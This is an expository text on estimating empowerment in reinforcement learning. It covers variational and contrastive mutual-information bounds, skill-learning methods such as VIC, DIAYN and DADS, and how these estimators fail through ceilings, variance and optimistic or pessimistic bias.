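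One method trains a model to predict a short code from an action sequence, and a second network to compute a code from the state that actually follows. A set of skills scores well if an observer could identify the agent's chosen skill from the predicted code. The method then subtracts the average mismatch between the two networks' codes. This penalty offsets the false gain when two action sequences have different predicted codes but lead to the same state, because the second network's code can't match both. Under certain assumptions, the set of skills that maximizes this score also maximizes the mutual information between skills and states.

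In another test world, each move sends the agent to the matching spot in one of four rooms, chosen at random, so it can control its position within a room but not which room it is in. It can also carry an object. Levy and colleagues' agent learned about 5,400 distinguishable skills there (12.4 bits). A comparison method reached 12.6 bits with access to the true simulator, but only 2.6 bits when it had to learn the simulator. In a deterministic task, driving a car up a hill, the comparison method did almost as well with a learned simulator as with the true one (8.7 against 8.8 bits), so randomness seems to have been the main difficulty. Levy and colleagues' method is limited to short horizons because its skills are fixed plans.

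### When the model is wrong

Errors in the model change the reward. The unreliable switch fails 10% of the time, so its true empowerment is 0.531 bits. If the model's estimated failure rate is 1%, the agent computes 1 − H(0.01) = 0.919 bits, and if it is 20%, the agent computes 0.278 bits. A model may well overestimate and underestimate empowerment equally often, but an agent that seeks high empowerment will favor the states where the model overestimates it.

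Suppose there are ten such switches and the agent tries each one ten times. Each switch has a 35% chance of working on all ten tries, so there is a 98.6% chance that at least one does. A model based on counts then gives any switch that never failed a failure rate of zero and a full bit of empowerment. The agent will almost certainly go to a switch that it overrates, although all ten are identical. More trials would correct the error, but the agent can collect a full bit per step by standing beside the switch without trying it again.

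Predicting several steps ahead can introduce a more systematic error. Jung and colleagues' procedure passes only the mean of each prediction to the next step, so it ignores the uncertainty built up in earlier steps. If each of three steps adds independent noise of equal variance, the procedure counts only a third of the total variance. When the agent's effect is large compared with the noise, this overstates empowerment by ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits in each direction. The ranking of states would stay the same if the error were equal everywhere, and Jung and colleagues consider it negligible over their short horizons. The error matters more if some places are noisier than others, because it inflates empowerment most in the noisy ones.

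One remedy is to treat the model's error as noise in the channel. *VIScore* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) does this for models that predict in a latent space. In one dimension, its measure is ½ log₂(1 + S/E), where S is the variance that the agent's actions produce in the predicted state and E is the variance of the model's prediction errors. If S is 15 and E is 1, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. If E rises to 5, it has 1 bit, even though the model predicts the same range of outcomes.

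This correction relies on an average, and Wu and colleagues warn that a planner can exploit a local error even when the average error is low. To test for this, they take a goal that an expert's actions actually reached, let a planner search inside the model, and measure how often it finds plans that the model rates above the expert's. A high rate suggests that the planner is exploiting the model's errors. They also cap the raw capacity measure's contribution to their overall score, because it stopped predicting planning success above a certain level.

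### When the model is unsure

An agent may also know that its model could be wrong. Suppose one of two levers turns a lamp on and the other turns it off, and the agent considers both arrangements equally likely. Its horizon is one pull.

If the agent averages the two possibilities into a single model, each lever turns the lamp on half the time in that model. Empowerment is then 0 bits, because the choice of lever doesn't change the prediction. If the agent instead computes empowerment under each possibility and averages the results, it gets 1 bit, because the levers give full control in both cases. In general, averaging the models first never gives a higher value than averaging the empowerments, because capacity is a convex function of the transition probabilities.

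The two procedures therefore treat unexplored places in opposite ways. An agent that averages its models computes low empowerment wherever it doesn't know what its actions do, so it tends to stay in places it already understands. An agent that averages empowerments may be drawn to a room full of unfamiliar levers, but it has no reason to pull one, because its score is already 1 bit and learning what each lever does won't raise it.

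Averaging the models also makes ignorance indistinguishable from noise. If the agent is 90% sure which lever is which, its averaged model is the same as the model of a switch that fails one time in ten, and empowerment is again 0.531 bits. A single pull would resolve the doubt about the levers, but the switch would stay unreliable however much the agent practiced. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) computes empowerment for each combination of a state and a belief. This lets the value change as the agent learns, but the calculation is still open-loop. If the agent had two pulls and could choose the second after seeing how the first affected the lamp, it could produce either result with certainty. Its empowerment would then be 1 bit even before it knew which lever was which.

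Jung and colleagues used a simpler correction in their experiment with a learned pendulum model. If c is the estimated empowerment of the state that an action leads to, N is the number of action sequences and u measures uncertainty about that action's result on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent uses the score

c + u(log₂ N − c)

At full uncertainty the score is log₂ N, the most that N sequences can provide. With 125 sequences this is 6.97 bits, so a state with an estimated empowerment of 2 bits and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 4.48. The bonus is deliberately optimistic and may exceed what any plausible model would allow. Because of it, the agent's early exploration of the pendulum was partly a search for information. As the predictions improved, the uncertainty u fell and the score approached plain empowerment, which in this small system happened within the first episode.

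## Variational lower bounds on empowerment

An agent can also estimate its empowerment with a decoder that infers each action from its result, as in Karl and colleagues' method. If the decoder can do this reliably, the actions carry a lot of information about the future state. The decoder doesn't have to predict the next state, and a poor decoder leads the agent to underestimate its empowerment, whereas a poor transition model can cause errors in either direction.

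### The Barber–Agakov bound

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the result reduces uncertainty about the action:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The agent knows the first term because it chooses its own actions. The second depends on the posterior p(a | s, s′), the probability that action a was the one that led from s to s′, which the agent usually can't calculate. In 2003 David Barber and Felix Agakov put a decoder q(a | s, s′) in its place. For any decoder,

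log p(a | s, s′) = log q(a | s, s′) + log [p(a | s, s′) / q(a | s, s′)]

The average of the left side over actions and outcomes is −H(A | S′, s). Substituting this into the first equation gives

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) + E[log q(a | s, s′)] + E[D(p ‖ q)]

where E is the average over actions and outcomes. D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), summed over actions, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the decoder. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Dropping it leaves the Barber–Agakov bound:

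I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log q(a | s, s′)]

The gap between the two sides is the average divergence, so a better decoder gives a tighter bound.

The table gives the bound for different decoders when the switch moves as chosen nine times in ten and the agent chooses up and down equally often. The decoders differ in the probability they assign to the action that matches the switch's final position.

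| Probability given to the matching action | Lower bound (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (uninformed) | 0 | 0.531 |
| 70% | 0.363 | 0.168 |
| 90% (correct) | 0.531 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.323 | 0.208 |
| 99.99% | −0.329 | 0.860 |

An overconfident decoder lowers the estimate and can even make it negative. An equally overconfident transition model raises it. For example, an agent whose model predicted a 1% failure rate computed 0.919 bits. The effects differ because the agent scores its decoder on what the switch really did but uses the model's predictions without checking them. If the agent trains and scores its decoder on outcomes generated by a learned model, it loses this protection against overestimates, because the result is then a bound on empowerment in the model.

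Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, note that the Barber–Agakov bound is often impossible to evaluate because the entropy of the input is unknown. For empowerment, the entropy is known because the input is the agent's own action. Belikov adds that decoding an action is usually easier than predicting a state. On a grid, for example, the agent could move to any of several neighbouring cells, but only one move leads to each.

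### Mohamed and Rezende's algorithm

For a fixed source distribution, the bound applies to ordinary mutual information. To approximate empowerment, Mohamed and Rezende improve the decoder and the source distribution in turn:

1. The agent acts and records the starting state, the K actions it took and the final state.
2. It trains the decoder by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network to give higher probability to the actions it actually took. The decoder infers the actions one at a time, using the two states and the previous action. With five possible actions and a horizon of 20, it needs 20 sets of five probabilities, not one probability for each of 95 trillion sequences.
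3. Each action sequence gets a score, u(s, a) = E[log₂ q(a | s, s′)], averaged over the outcomes of that sequence. For the current decoder, the best source distribution is 2^(βu(s, a)) / Z(s), where the normaliser Z(s) is the sum of 2^(βu(s, a)) over all sequences and β is a positive constant, equal to 1 in the plain bound.
4. The estimate of empowerment is (1/β) log₂ Z(s). The agent then returns to step 1 with the new source distribution.

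With a correct decoder, both settings of the unreliable switch score −0.469. If β is 1, Z is 2 × 2^(−0.469) = 1.445, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.531 bits, the correct value.

In the earlier example with one sure action and one uncertain action, the source distribution starts with equal weights. A correct decoder then gives the sure action a score of −0.585 and the uncertain action a score of −0.792, so the probability of the uncertain action falls from 0.5 to 0.464. This is the same first step as in the Arimoto–Blahut method, which Mohamed and Rezende derive from their own method by assuming a perfect decoder. The estimate from the normaliser is 0.315 bits after one round and 0.319 after two, approaching the true value of 0.322.

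Computing Z by summing over every action sequence would again take time exponential in the sequence length, so Mohamed and Rezende train two more networks. One, h(a | s), represents the source distribution, and the other, ψ(s), represents log Z(s). Training minimises the squared difference between β log q(a | s, s′) and log h(a | s) + ψ(s). The agent can then estimate a state's empowerment as ψ(s)/β, without searching over actions.

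### Limiting the entropy of actions

When actions are continuous, the bound can grow without limit, just as unlimited power gives the Gaussian channel infinite capacity. Each time an agent doubles the spread of the forces it applies, the entropy of the action rises by 1 bit, while the uncertainty about the action given its result hardly changes.

Mohamed and Rezende respond by capping the entropy of the source distribution. The cap introduces a factor of 1/β on the entropy in the objective, and the value of β depends on the cap. Belikov suggests restricting the range of the actions directly.

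With a finite set of actions, the entropy can't diverge, but β still affects the result. In a deterministic world where every sequence leads to a different state, the estimate with a perfect decoder is the true empowerment divided by β. Setting β to 2 therefore halves the estimate, while setting it to ½ doubles it, so it is no longer a lower bound.

### Comparison with exact values

Mohamed and Rezende checked their method against the Arimoto–Blahut method in grid worlds with at most 400 states, using five actions and a horizon of K = 5. Their networks took 20 × 20-pixel images as input. The two methods produced matching maps of empowerment, with peaks at the centres of a large room and a cross-shaped room, and near the doors in a two-room world.

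In the two-room world, the estimated and exact values had a correlation of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90. This suggests that the estimates ranked the cells correctly but were off in scale or by a constant. Such estimates are good enough for an agent that only needs to know which cell is better. The test is less informative about harder worlds, because only the agent could move in these rooms.

### Why they avoided a transition model

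Mohamed and Rezende considered accurate models of the environment too hard to learn, especially from images. Their bound doesn't need a model. The transition probabilities only determine how often each outcome occurs, so the agent can act, record what happens and average the results.

Mohamed and Rezende developed two versions that use a model. One draws a fixed set of action sequences and adjusts their weights with an approximate Arimoto–Blahut update, which requires computation that grows with the square of the number of sequences. The other follows gradients through a differentiable model, and Karl and colleagues published a similar approach two years later. Both versions were less efficient than the model-free method, although they acknowledge that a good model could speed up learning and transfer to other settings.

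An agent may still need a model to use the estimate, because knowing the empowerment of each state doesn't tell it which action leads to the state with the highest empowerment. A greedy agent has to predict the next state for every action it considers, unless it learns the value of its actions by trial and error.

### From action sequences to skills

A decoder for action sequences can only measure open-loop empowerment. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC), replace the sequence with a skill z, whose policy π(a | s, z) can respond to events. If S_f is the state in which the skill ends, the objective is

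I(Z; S_f | s₀) ≥ H(Z | s₀) + E[log q(z | s₀, s_f)]

This is the Barber–Agakov bound again, but the agent now improves the skills themselves as well as the decoder. It picks a skill, follows it to the end and receives the reward

log q(z | s₀, s_f) − log p(z | s₀)

where p(z | s₀) is the probability of picking that skill. With 30 equally likely skills, the reward is log₂(0.9 × 30) = 4.75 bits if the decoder gives the right skill a probability of 90%, and zero if the decoder has no idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning then changes the policies so that different skills end in different places. The average reward from a starting state is an estimate of its empowerment. The algorithm already tracks this average to make training less noisy, so the estimate costs nothing extra.

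This version worked with simple function approximators but failed with neural networks, partly because the reward kept changing as the decoder learned. In a second version, Gregor and colleagues dropped the explicit skills. One network chooses each action, and another, which also sees the final observation, infers it. The reward is

Σ [log q(a_t | history, s_f) − log π(a_t | history)]

summed over the steps t. The robot that copies a dealer's cards would earn nothing from this, because the card fixes the action and both terms are zero. The second network needs the history for this to work. Belikov describes a similar objective whose decoder sees only the first and last states. If the dealer removes each card after showing it, the robot's reward is −1 bit per card, so that objective isn't a mutual information at all.

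Gregor and colleagues tested the second version in a 25 × 25 grid of four rooms, where random pushes disturbed the agent's movements. Over 25 steps, an agent that could respond to the pushes learned to reach the equivalent of about 46 distinguishable states (5.5 bits), compared with about 5 (2.2 bits) for an agent that saw only the start and the end.

In another test, the agent saw pictures of two handwritten digits. Its actions could raise or lower either digit, but the environment chose the handwriting at random. There were 60,000² possible images but only 100 combinations of digits. The agent's empowerment corresponded to 99.5 states, so it had learned to control the digits almost completely without learning to predict the handwriting.

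### Decoding the skill at every step

VIC rewards a skill only for where it ends. Two skills that go round opposite sides of a pillar and meet at the same door would earn nothing for being different. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN), train the decoder on every state the agent visits, which also gives more frequent feedback. Their objective is

H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

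The first two terms together are the mutual information between skills and states. The third term rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. A skill that acts randomly near states that another skill visits is easily mistaken for that other skill, so this term pushes the skills apart. At each step the agent receives a reward of log q(z | s) − log p(z), and the learning algorithm adds the reward for randomness separately.

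DIAYN also keeps p(z) uniform. VIC can learn p(z), but then the skills that are easiest to distinguish get more practice and become even easier to distinguish. When Eysenbach and colleagues ran VIC on a simulated two-legged runner, it soon used only a handful of skills. With DIAYN, simulated robots learned to run, hop and do flips without being given a task.

The DIAYN objective measures empowerment less directly, because its randomness term isn't part of any mutual information between skills and states, and the starting state doesn't appear in the formula. The agent learns varied skills from wherever its episodes begin, but it doesn't learn a value for each state that it could use to decide where to go.

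### Predicting the state from the skill

A method can also estimate the same kind of information in the forward direction. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (DADS), maximise

I(S′; Z | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | s, Z)

where S′ is the next state. The network is now a predictor, q(s′ | s, z), which estimates where a skill will take the agent next. The reward is

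log q(s′ | s, z) − log [(1/L) Σ q(s′ | s, zᵢ)]

where the sum runs over L skills drawn at random. It is high when the transition is likely under the chosen skill and unlikely under the others. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) distinguishes the three methods by what identifies the skill: the final state in VIC, the visited states in DIAYN, and the transitions in DADS. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) found no method other than DADS that worked in the forward direction.

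Predicting states is harder than decoding skills, but the predictor is more useful because it is a learned model of what each skill does. When the agent later receives a task, it can use the predictor to simulate different orders of skills and choose the best, which it can't do with a decoder.

The disadvantage of the forward direction is that it needs H(S′ | s), the entropy of the next state, which the agent doesn't know, unlike the entropy of its own choices. DADS approximates H(S′ | s) with the average over random skills in its reward. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that any such approximation can only raise the estimate, so the result is not a true lower bound.

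For example, suppose one skill always goes to the left room and another to the right room. In the left room, the agent must be using the first skill, so its next step gives no further information about the skill. But the reward compares this step with what the second skill would do there. If the predictor expects the second skill to lead somewhere else, the reward is 1 bit. That may be a fair measure of what the agent could do in the left room, but it relies on a prediction for a skill the agent has never used there. Sharma and colleagues consider the approximation reasonable for walking and running, where every skill should work from any position.

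### Contrastive estimators and the Donsker–Varadhan bound

Both decoders and predictors output probabilities, which is difficult when the thing they infer has many dimensions. A critic is a network that outputs a single number, f(a, s′), for how well an action and an outcome match. InfoNCE, the most common contrastive estimator, trains the critic to pick the action that really led to s′ out of a batch of N. If a₁ is the real one and the others are random draws from the same source distribution, then

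I(A; S′ | s) ≥ E[log₂ (2^f(a₁, s′) / ((1/N) Σ 2^f(aⱼ, s′)))]

where the sum includes a₁. Poole and colleagues gave the first proof that this is a lower bound. For the unreliable switch, the best critic with a batch of two gives 0.266 bits, because half the time the random action is the same as the real one and there is nothing to distinguish. Larger batches bring the value closer to 0.531, although it can never exceed log₂ N.

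The Donsker–Varadhan bound also uses a critic, here called T:

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ E[T(a, s′)] − log₂ E_mixed[2^T(a, s′)]

The first average is over real pairs of actions and outcomes. The second, E_mixed, is over pairs whose action and outcome come from separate trials, so any match between them is due to chance. Even a crude critic gives a valid bound. If T is 1 when the switch's position matches the action and 0 otherwise, the bound is 0.9 − log₂ 1.5 = 0.315 bits, while the best critic gives the full 0.531 bits.

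Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) trains a network to maximise this expression, but with limited samples its estimate may exceed the true value. *ML-PWS* (2025) treats MINE and InfoNCE as two ways of computing the Donsker–Varadhan bound. Poole and colleagues derive both from the Barber–Agakov bound by building a decoder out of the source distribution and the critic's scores. The action's entropy then cancels out, so samples alone are enough to compute the estimate.

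For empowerment, the real and mixed pairs must share a starting state. Programs often create mixed pairs by shuffling a whole batch of experience, and Belikov shows that this measures something else:

I(S, A; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(A; S′ | S)

Suppose the batch comes equally from eight sealed rooms where the agent's actions have no effect. You can still tell from the final state which room the agent started in, so shuffling gives an estimate of 3 bits even though the agent's empowerment is zero.

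### Effective empowerment or the maximum

These bounds can underestimate empowerment because the decoder or critic is imperfect, or because the agent's behaviour doesn't make full use of its control. Training a better network fixes only the first problem. If the agent sets the unreliable switch to "up" nine times in ten, its effective empowerment is 0.211 bits, and even a perfect decoder gives that value instead of the true empowerment of 0.531 bits.

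Contrastive and Donsker–Varadhan estimators therefore measure only effective empowerment when they use experience from a given policy. For example, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses InfoNCE to estimate effective empowerment up to an additive constant, which doesn't change which behaviour scores highest. DIAYN and DADS raise the effective empowerment of their skills, averaged over the states they visit. From each starting state, Mohamed and Rezende's algorithm aims for the maximum over action sequences, and VIC aims for the maximum over skills. They can still fall short if training stops too early or there are too few skills.

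Ji and colleagues use two policies to adapt a skill-learning method so that the agent seeks empowerment. The first policy carries out skills, and a contrastive classifier is used to identify the skill from the starting state and a later state. The classifier's average score over several skills is an approximate lower bound on effective empowerment from that starting state, and therefore on empowerment. The second policy receives this average as its reward. In each training episode, the second policy chooses where the agent goes, and the first policy then carries out a random skill from there.

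In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) warn that effective empowerment can be a very weak bound on the maximum. They try to estimate the maximum from existing recordings alone. A decoder can't learn skills directly from these recordings, because they don't show which skill the agent was using.

Their method instead learns where a skill would lead by linking individual recorded transitions, including transitions from different episodes, so it can evaluate skills that no agent has carried out. It adjusts these skills to lead to different places, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, and then computes their effective empowerment. The resulting maps gave higher values to states with more varied futures, and using them as a bonus improved exploration in later tasks. But the destinations are predictions,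 and if the method wrongly links two transitions, it may count a skill that would fail in practice, so the estimate can again be too high.

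## How the estimators fail

An estimator's error usually varies from state to state, so an agent that relies on the estimates can head for the wrong states.

### Ceilings

An estimate based on K skills never exceeds log₂ K, which is 5.64 bits for 50 skills. Suppose an agent can reach 64 distinguishable outcomes from one state and 1,024 from another. Empowerment is 6 bits in the first state and 10 in the second, but with 50 skills both estimates are at most 5.64 bits, and the agent has no reason to choose the second. An InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed log₂ N for a batch of N samples, which is 10 bits for 1,024 samples.

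InfoNCE starts to underestimate empowerment before the true value reaches the estimator's ceiling. If 1,024 equally likely actions lead to 1,024 different outcomes, the true value is 10 bits. With a batch of 1,024, even a perfect critic gives only about 9.2 bits on average, because the randomly drawn actions often include copies of the real one.

When an estimator reaches its ceiling, the map of empowerment is flat, with values close to log₂ K or log₂ N. Using more skills or larger batches raises the ceiling, but the computation grows quickly because the critic has to score every input in the batch against every output, as Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*. Raising the ceiling from 10 bits to 20 takes a batch of about a million samples instead of a thousand, and about a trillion scores instead of a million.

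### What a finite sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every estimator with nothing but samples to work from. Take any procedure that turns N samples into a number and that, whatever the distribution, has at least a 99% chance of returning a number no higher than the true mutual information. If N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96% the number it returns is no more than

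2 ln N + 5

The unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits, so a thousand samples can certify at most 27 bits and a million at most 47.

The proof relies on the fact that N samples can't rule out a much simpler distribution. This distribution keeps the most common outcomes unchanged and replaces all the rare ones with on the order of N² equally likely substitutes. A sample of size N would almost never contain the same substitute twice, so it would look just like a sample from the original distribution. But the simpler distribution has so few outcomes that its entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A lower bound computed from the sample must hold for every distribution, including this one, so it can't exceed that limit either.

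Methods that compare samples of real pairs with samples of mixed pairs have a tighter limit of ln N nats, or log₂ N bits. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) expresses this limit as a required sample size that grows exponentially with the mutual information. The paper that introduced MINE had claimed that the required sample size grows only polynomially, but McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misapplied inequality.

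With fifty samples, the general limit already allows up to 18.5 bits, well above the 12.4 bits that Levy and colleagues' agent learned. The limit becomes a problem for empowerment when the channel's output is a long trajectory. On the open grid, 20 free moves give 46.4 bits, which would take about 800,000 samples to certify.

An agent can also avoid the limit because it knows how it chose its actions. Suppose it picks 20 moves at random, and a decoder fixed in advance recovers the whole sequence in each of 1,000 new trials. With 99% confidence, the decoder's error rate is below 0.5%. Fano's inequality then implies that the actions carry at least 46 bits, although the theorem would allow only 27 from the same number of samples. The two results are consistent because the theorem's proof relies on a simpler world, in which the agent would have chosen among far fewer sequences than it knows it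 did. McAllester and Stratos note that bounds designed for particular distributions might escape their result. The Barber–Agakov bound can use the known action distribution, which gives it an advantage over methods that treat that distribution as unknown, but training the decoder may still take a lot of experience.

McAllester and Stratos propose another estimator, which trains one model for each of the two entropies in the formula for mutual information and subtracts the results. Each model overestimates its entropy, so the difference could be too high or too low. The estimator still beat the variational lower bounds in their synthetic tests.

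### Rare pairs and unstable estimates

The Donsker–Varadhan bound has no ceiling, but its estimates can vary greatly because a few rare pairs can dominate its second term, which uses the average of 2^T over mixed pairs.

In the earlier example of 1,024 actions with 1,024 different outcomes, suppose the critic gives T = 10 to a matching pair and −10 to any other. With unlimited samples the bound is 10 bits, which is correct. But a mixed pair matches by chance once in 1,024 draws, so a batch of 100 mixed pairs has a 91% chance of containing no match. The average of 2^T is then 2⁻¹⁰, and the estimate is 20 bits. If the batch contains one match, the estimate is 6.6 bits. Training can make the problem worse, because when a batch contains no match, the critic can raise the estimate without limit by lowering T for all the mixed pairs.

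Song and Ermon proved that this instability remains even when the critic is perfect. With a large number n of mixed pairs, the variance of the estimate, in squared nats, is at least about

(2^I − 1) / n

where I is the true mutual information in bits. With 10 bits and 1,024 pairs, the typical error is at least about 1.4 bits. Each additional bit of mutual information doubles the number of pairs needed to keep the error the same.

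Their remedy, called SMILE, clips 2^T to a fixed range to limit how much any mixed pair can affect the average. If the range in the example is 2⁻⁵ to 2⁵, the estimate is 15 bits without a match and 11.5 with one, so it varies much less. But with unlimited samples it would settle at 14 bits instead of 10, so it is no longer a lower bound. On a benchmark with known answers, clipping cut the variance by nearly two orders of magnitude compared with a similar unclipped estimator, with about the same bias. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021) describes SMILE as generally unstable because it clips only the second term.

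Song and Ermon also tested whether estimators satisfy basic properties of mutual information. Independent variables should share none, further processing should not create any, and two independent copies of a problem should contain twice as much as one. No estimator passed every test on images. The critic-based methods failed the doubling test when mutual information was high, and their estimates for two images were often barely higher than for one. An agent using such an estimator might assign little value to controlling a second lever once it controlled the first. Methods that model the distributions directly did well on the doubling test but failed the other two. Song and Ermon conclude that these estimators' practical successes may have little to do with mutual information.

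These problems still influence the choice of method. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) train a language model to keep a short running summary and reward it for the information the summary contains. They rejected InfoNCE because of its ceiling, and SMILE and a related estimator because of their variance, and chose a bound of the Barber–Agakov form.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar states

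When an agent reaches a state for the first time, the decoder has no data from which to identify the skill. If it assigns every skill equal probability, the skill reward is zero, compared with up to log₂ K in a familiar state where the skills are easy to tell apart. If it assigns high probability to the wrong skill, the reward is negative. The agent therefore loses reward by exploring, even if the decoder could learn to distinguish the skills perfectly in the new state after enough examples.

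The decoder may be unsure which skill the agent used because different skills lead to the same state, in which case the skills need to change. It may also be unsure because it has little data, in which case the agent should return to the state and collect more. The ordinary reward is low in both cases, so it discourages the visits that would improve the decoder. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) calls this pessimistic exploration.

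Their remedy, DISDAIN, trains N decoders from different random starting points and adds a bonus for disagreement among them:

H(average of the N predictions) − average of the N entropies

Suppose there are two skills and two decoders. In an unfamiliar state, one decoder assigns probability 1 to the first skill, and the other assigns probability 1 to the second. Their average prediction is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction has an entropy of zero, so the bonus is 1 bit. In a familiar state that both skills visit equally often, both decoders predict 50/50 and the bonus is zero. The method relies on the decoders' initial predictions differing, because if they all predicted a uniform distribution in new states, the agent would get no bonus there.

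Strouse and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms with 104 cells. The agent started in a corner and could end a 20-step episode in any of 103 cells, so the best possible set of skills gives log₂ 103 = 6.7 bits. Without a bonus, the agent barely left the first room and learned the equivalent of fewer than 30 skills (4.9 bits). With the DISDAIN bonus, it explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many, and the best runs reached about 90 skills (6.5 bits). These figures come from the best 10 of 20 runs for each method. Using two decoders without the bonus helped only a little. The additional skills also helped the agent reach a chosen target cell more often when it ran the skill that the decoder associated with that cell.

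In the small grid, a simple bonus for rarely visited cells worked about as well as DISDAIN. In 57 Atari games, where the agent had up to 64 skills and saw only the screen, DISDAIN increased the number of skills across the suite. Random network distillation, a standard novelty bonus, did not help at any weight and did harm when it was as large as the skill reward. Strouse and colleagues suggest that it failed because novelty bonuses were designed for fixed rewards, while the skill reward changes throughout training.

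*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) observes that the first skills to reach a new area use up the disagreement bonus for the others, because the data they collect makes the decoders agree. The other skills may stay in the easy region near the start, where the decoders have agreed for a long time.

Even with a perfect decoder, an agent can fail to explore. In an example from Belikov, an agent starts at the centre of a disc and can see its position. It can divide the disc into slices like a cake, one for each skill, but the decoder can identify the skill as reliably after a short step into a slice as after a walk to the edge. The agent can therefore collect the full reward near its starting point, and adding skills may only make the slices thinner. Decoder disagreement doesn't fix this, because the estimate is already correct. Belikov suggests adding a reward for visiting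 distant or novel states, although, judging by the Atari results, such a reward may be hard to combine with skill learning.

### A good estimate of the wrong quantity

An accurate estimator can still measure the wrong thing. Belikov uses a strategy game to show how this can happen when a program creates mixed pairs by shuffling future frames across a whole batch. The current frame shows a base with five workers in daylight, and the true future frame shows almost the same scene a few seconds later. The mixed pairs contain future frames from other parts of the map, with different armies. The critic can identify the true future frame without using the agent's action, so the training error drops almost to zero and the critic never learns what the action did. A learned model can supply harder alternatives by simulating other actions from the same starting point.

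A more common error is to use effective empowerment, which is measured with the agent's current skills, in place of the maximum. This can reverse a ranking. A robot that has practised mostly in a corridor may score higher there than in an open field, even though its maximum empowerment is higher in the field. Improving the skills reduces the error, but the maximum remains unknown.

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) analyse skill learning methods like DIAYN, which maximise the mutual information between skills and visited states. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the fractions of (discounted) time it spends in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one of the best policies lies at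 a corner, and every corner is best for some such reward.

Skills that maximise mutual information all lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some task. But in a world with |S| states and |A| actions, this kind of learning finds at most |S| different skills, apart from special cases where distances coincide, while there may be as many as |A|^|S| corners. With two actions and ten states, that is up to 1,024 corners and at most ten skills. The limit arises because, at channel capacity, every skill in use must be equally far from the average of the skills, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same condition governs the Arimoto–Blahut method. Each new skill adds an equation that the average must satisfy, and after |S| skills the average is fully determined. In one world with three states, the best solution used only two skills.

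Beyond this point, giving the agent more skill labels only produces duplicate skills. An agent that just picks its best existing skill for a new task will often do worse than it could have.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a positive result. Suppose the agent starts from some distribution over states, an adversary chooses a reward, and the agent adapts. The agent's loss is the reward it still misses plus the divergence between its new distribution and its old one. The worst-case loss is lowest when the agent starts from the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information, and this lowest loss equals the mutual information. This makes these skills a sound starting point for learning. However, the result assumes that the agent can change its state distribution directly and exactly, without collecting data or adjusting a neural network, so an ordinary learning algorithm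 may not benefit as much.

### Estimating the maximum from recordings

Garg and colleagues' method works from recordings alone and uses K = 50 equally likely skills. It defines empowerment as the largest mutual information that any set of policies could create between the skill and a future state s⁺. That state lies k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^k, which averages 99 steps when γ = 0.99.

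The method trains three parts together:

1. Occupancy models predict how likely each skill is to lead to each future state. They rely on the recursion

   p(s⁺ | s, a) = (1 − γ)[s⁺ = s] + γE[p(s⁺ | s′)]

   where the bracket is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. The future of a state is either the state itself or the future of the next state, so single recorded transitions are enough to train the models.
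2. A policy for each skill maximises effective empowerment according to these models. The program calculates how empowerment at s would change if one skill acted differently there and everything else stayed the same. A penalty keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones.
3. A representation turns each predicted future into a bell curve in a space of 256 dimensions. This makes it easy to draw samples, which the method needs to compute the mutual information.

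After training, the effective empowerment of the learned policy serves as the estimate of the maximum.

The policy adds a small amount of random noise to every action. Without it, in a deterministic world, even paths very close together would count as fully distinct, and every state where the skills' paths separate would score γ log₂ 50 = 5.59 bits. (The factor γ appears because the future state is sometimes the current one, which carries no information about the skill.) Noise widens each path, so nearby paths overlap and the score depends on how far apart the skills go. Other designers add noise to the final state for much the same reason.

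In theory, less noise should raise the estimates towards the ceiling. But when Garg and colleagues varied the noise over three orders of magnitude in a maze, the average estimate hardly changed, possibly because the bell curves have a fixed width, which blurs the paths even when the actions are almost exact.

The penalty for departing from the recorded actions matters more. In one set of recordings, a four-legged robot near a ball almost always dribbled it. With a strong penalty, every skill also involved dribbling, and the map showed low empowerment where the ball was, but a penalty ten times weaker produced a peak there. Garg and colleagues report that good settings span only about one order of magnitude.

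They compared their method with four earlier estimators, which they had to adapt because the originals learn by acting:

| Adapted estimator | What it compares with the future state | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|
| DADS, 15 skills | A skill label | At its ceiling (3.91 bits) almost everywhere |
| Contrastive critic | The recorded action | Coarse trends only, with much noise |
| InfoNCE with 7 generated alternatives | The action | Failed; ceiling of 3 bits |
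| Donsker–Varadhan | The action | Almost unbounded values |

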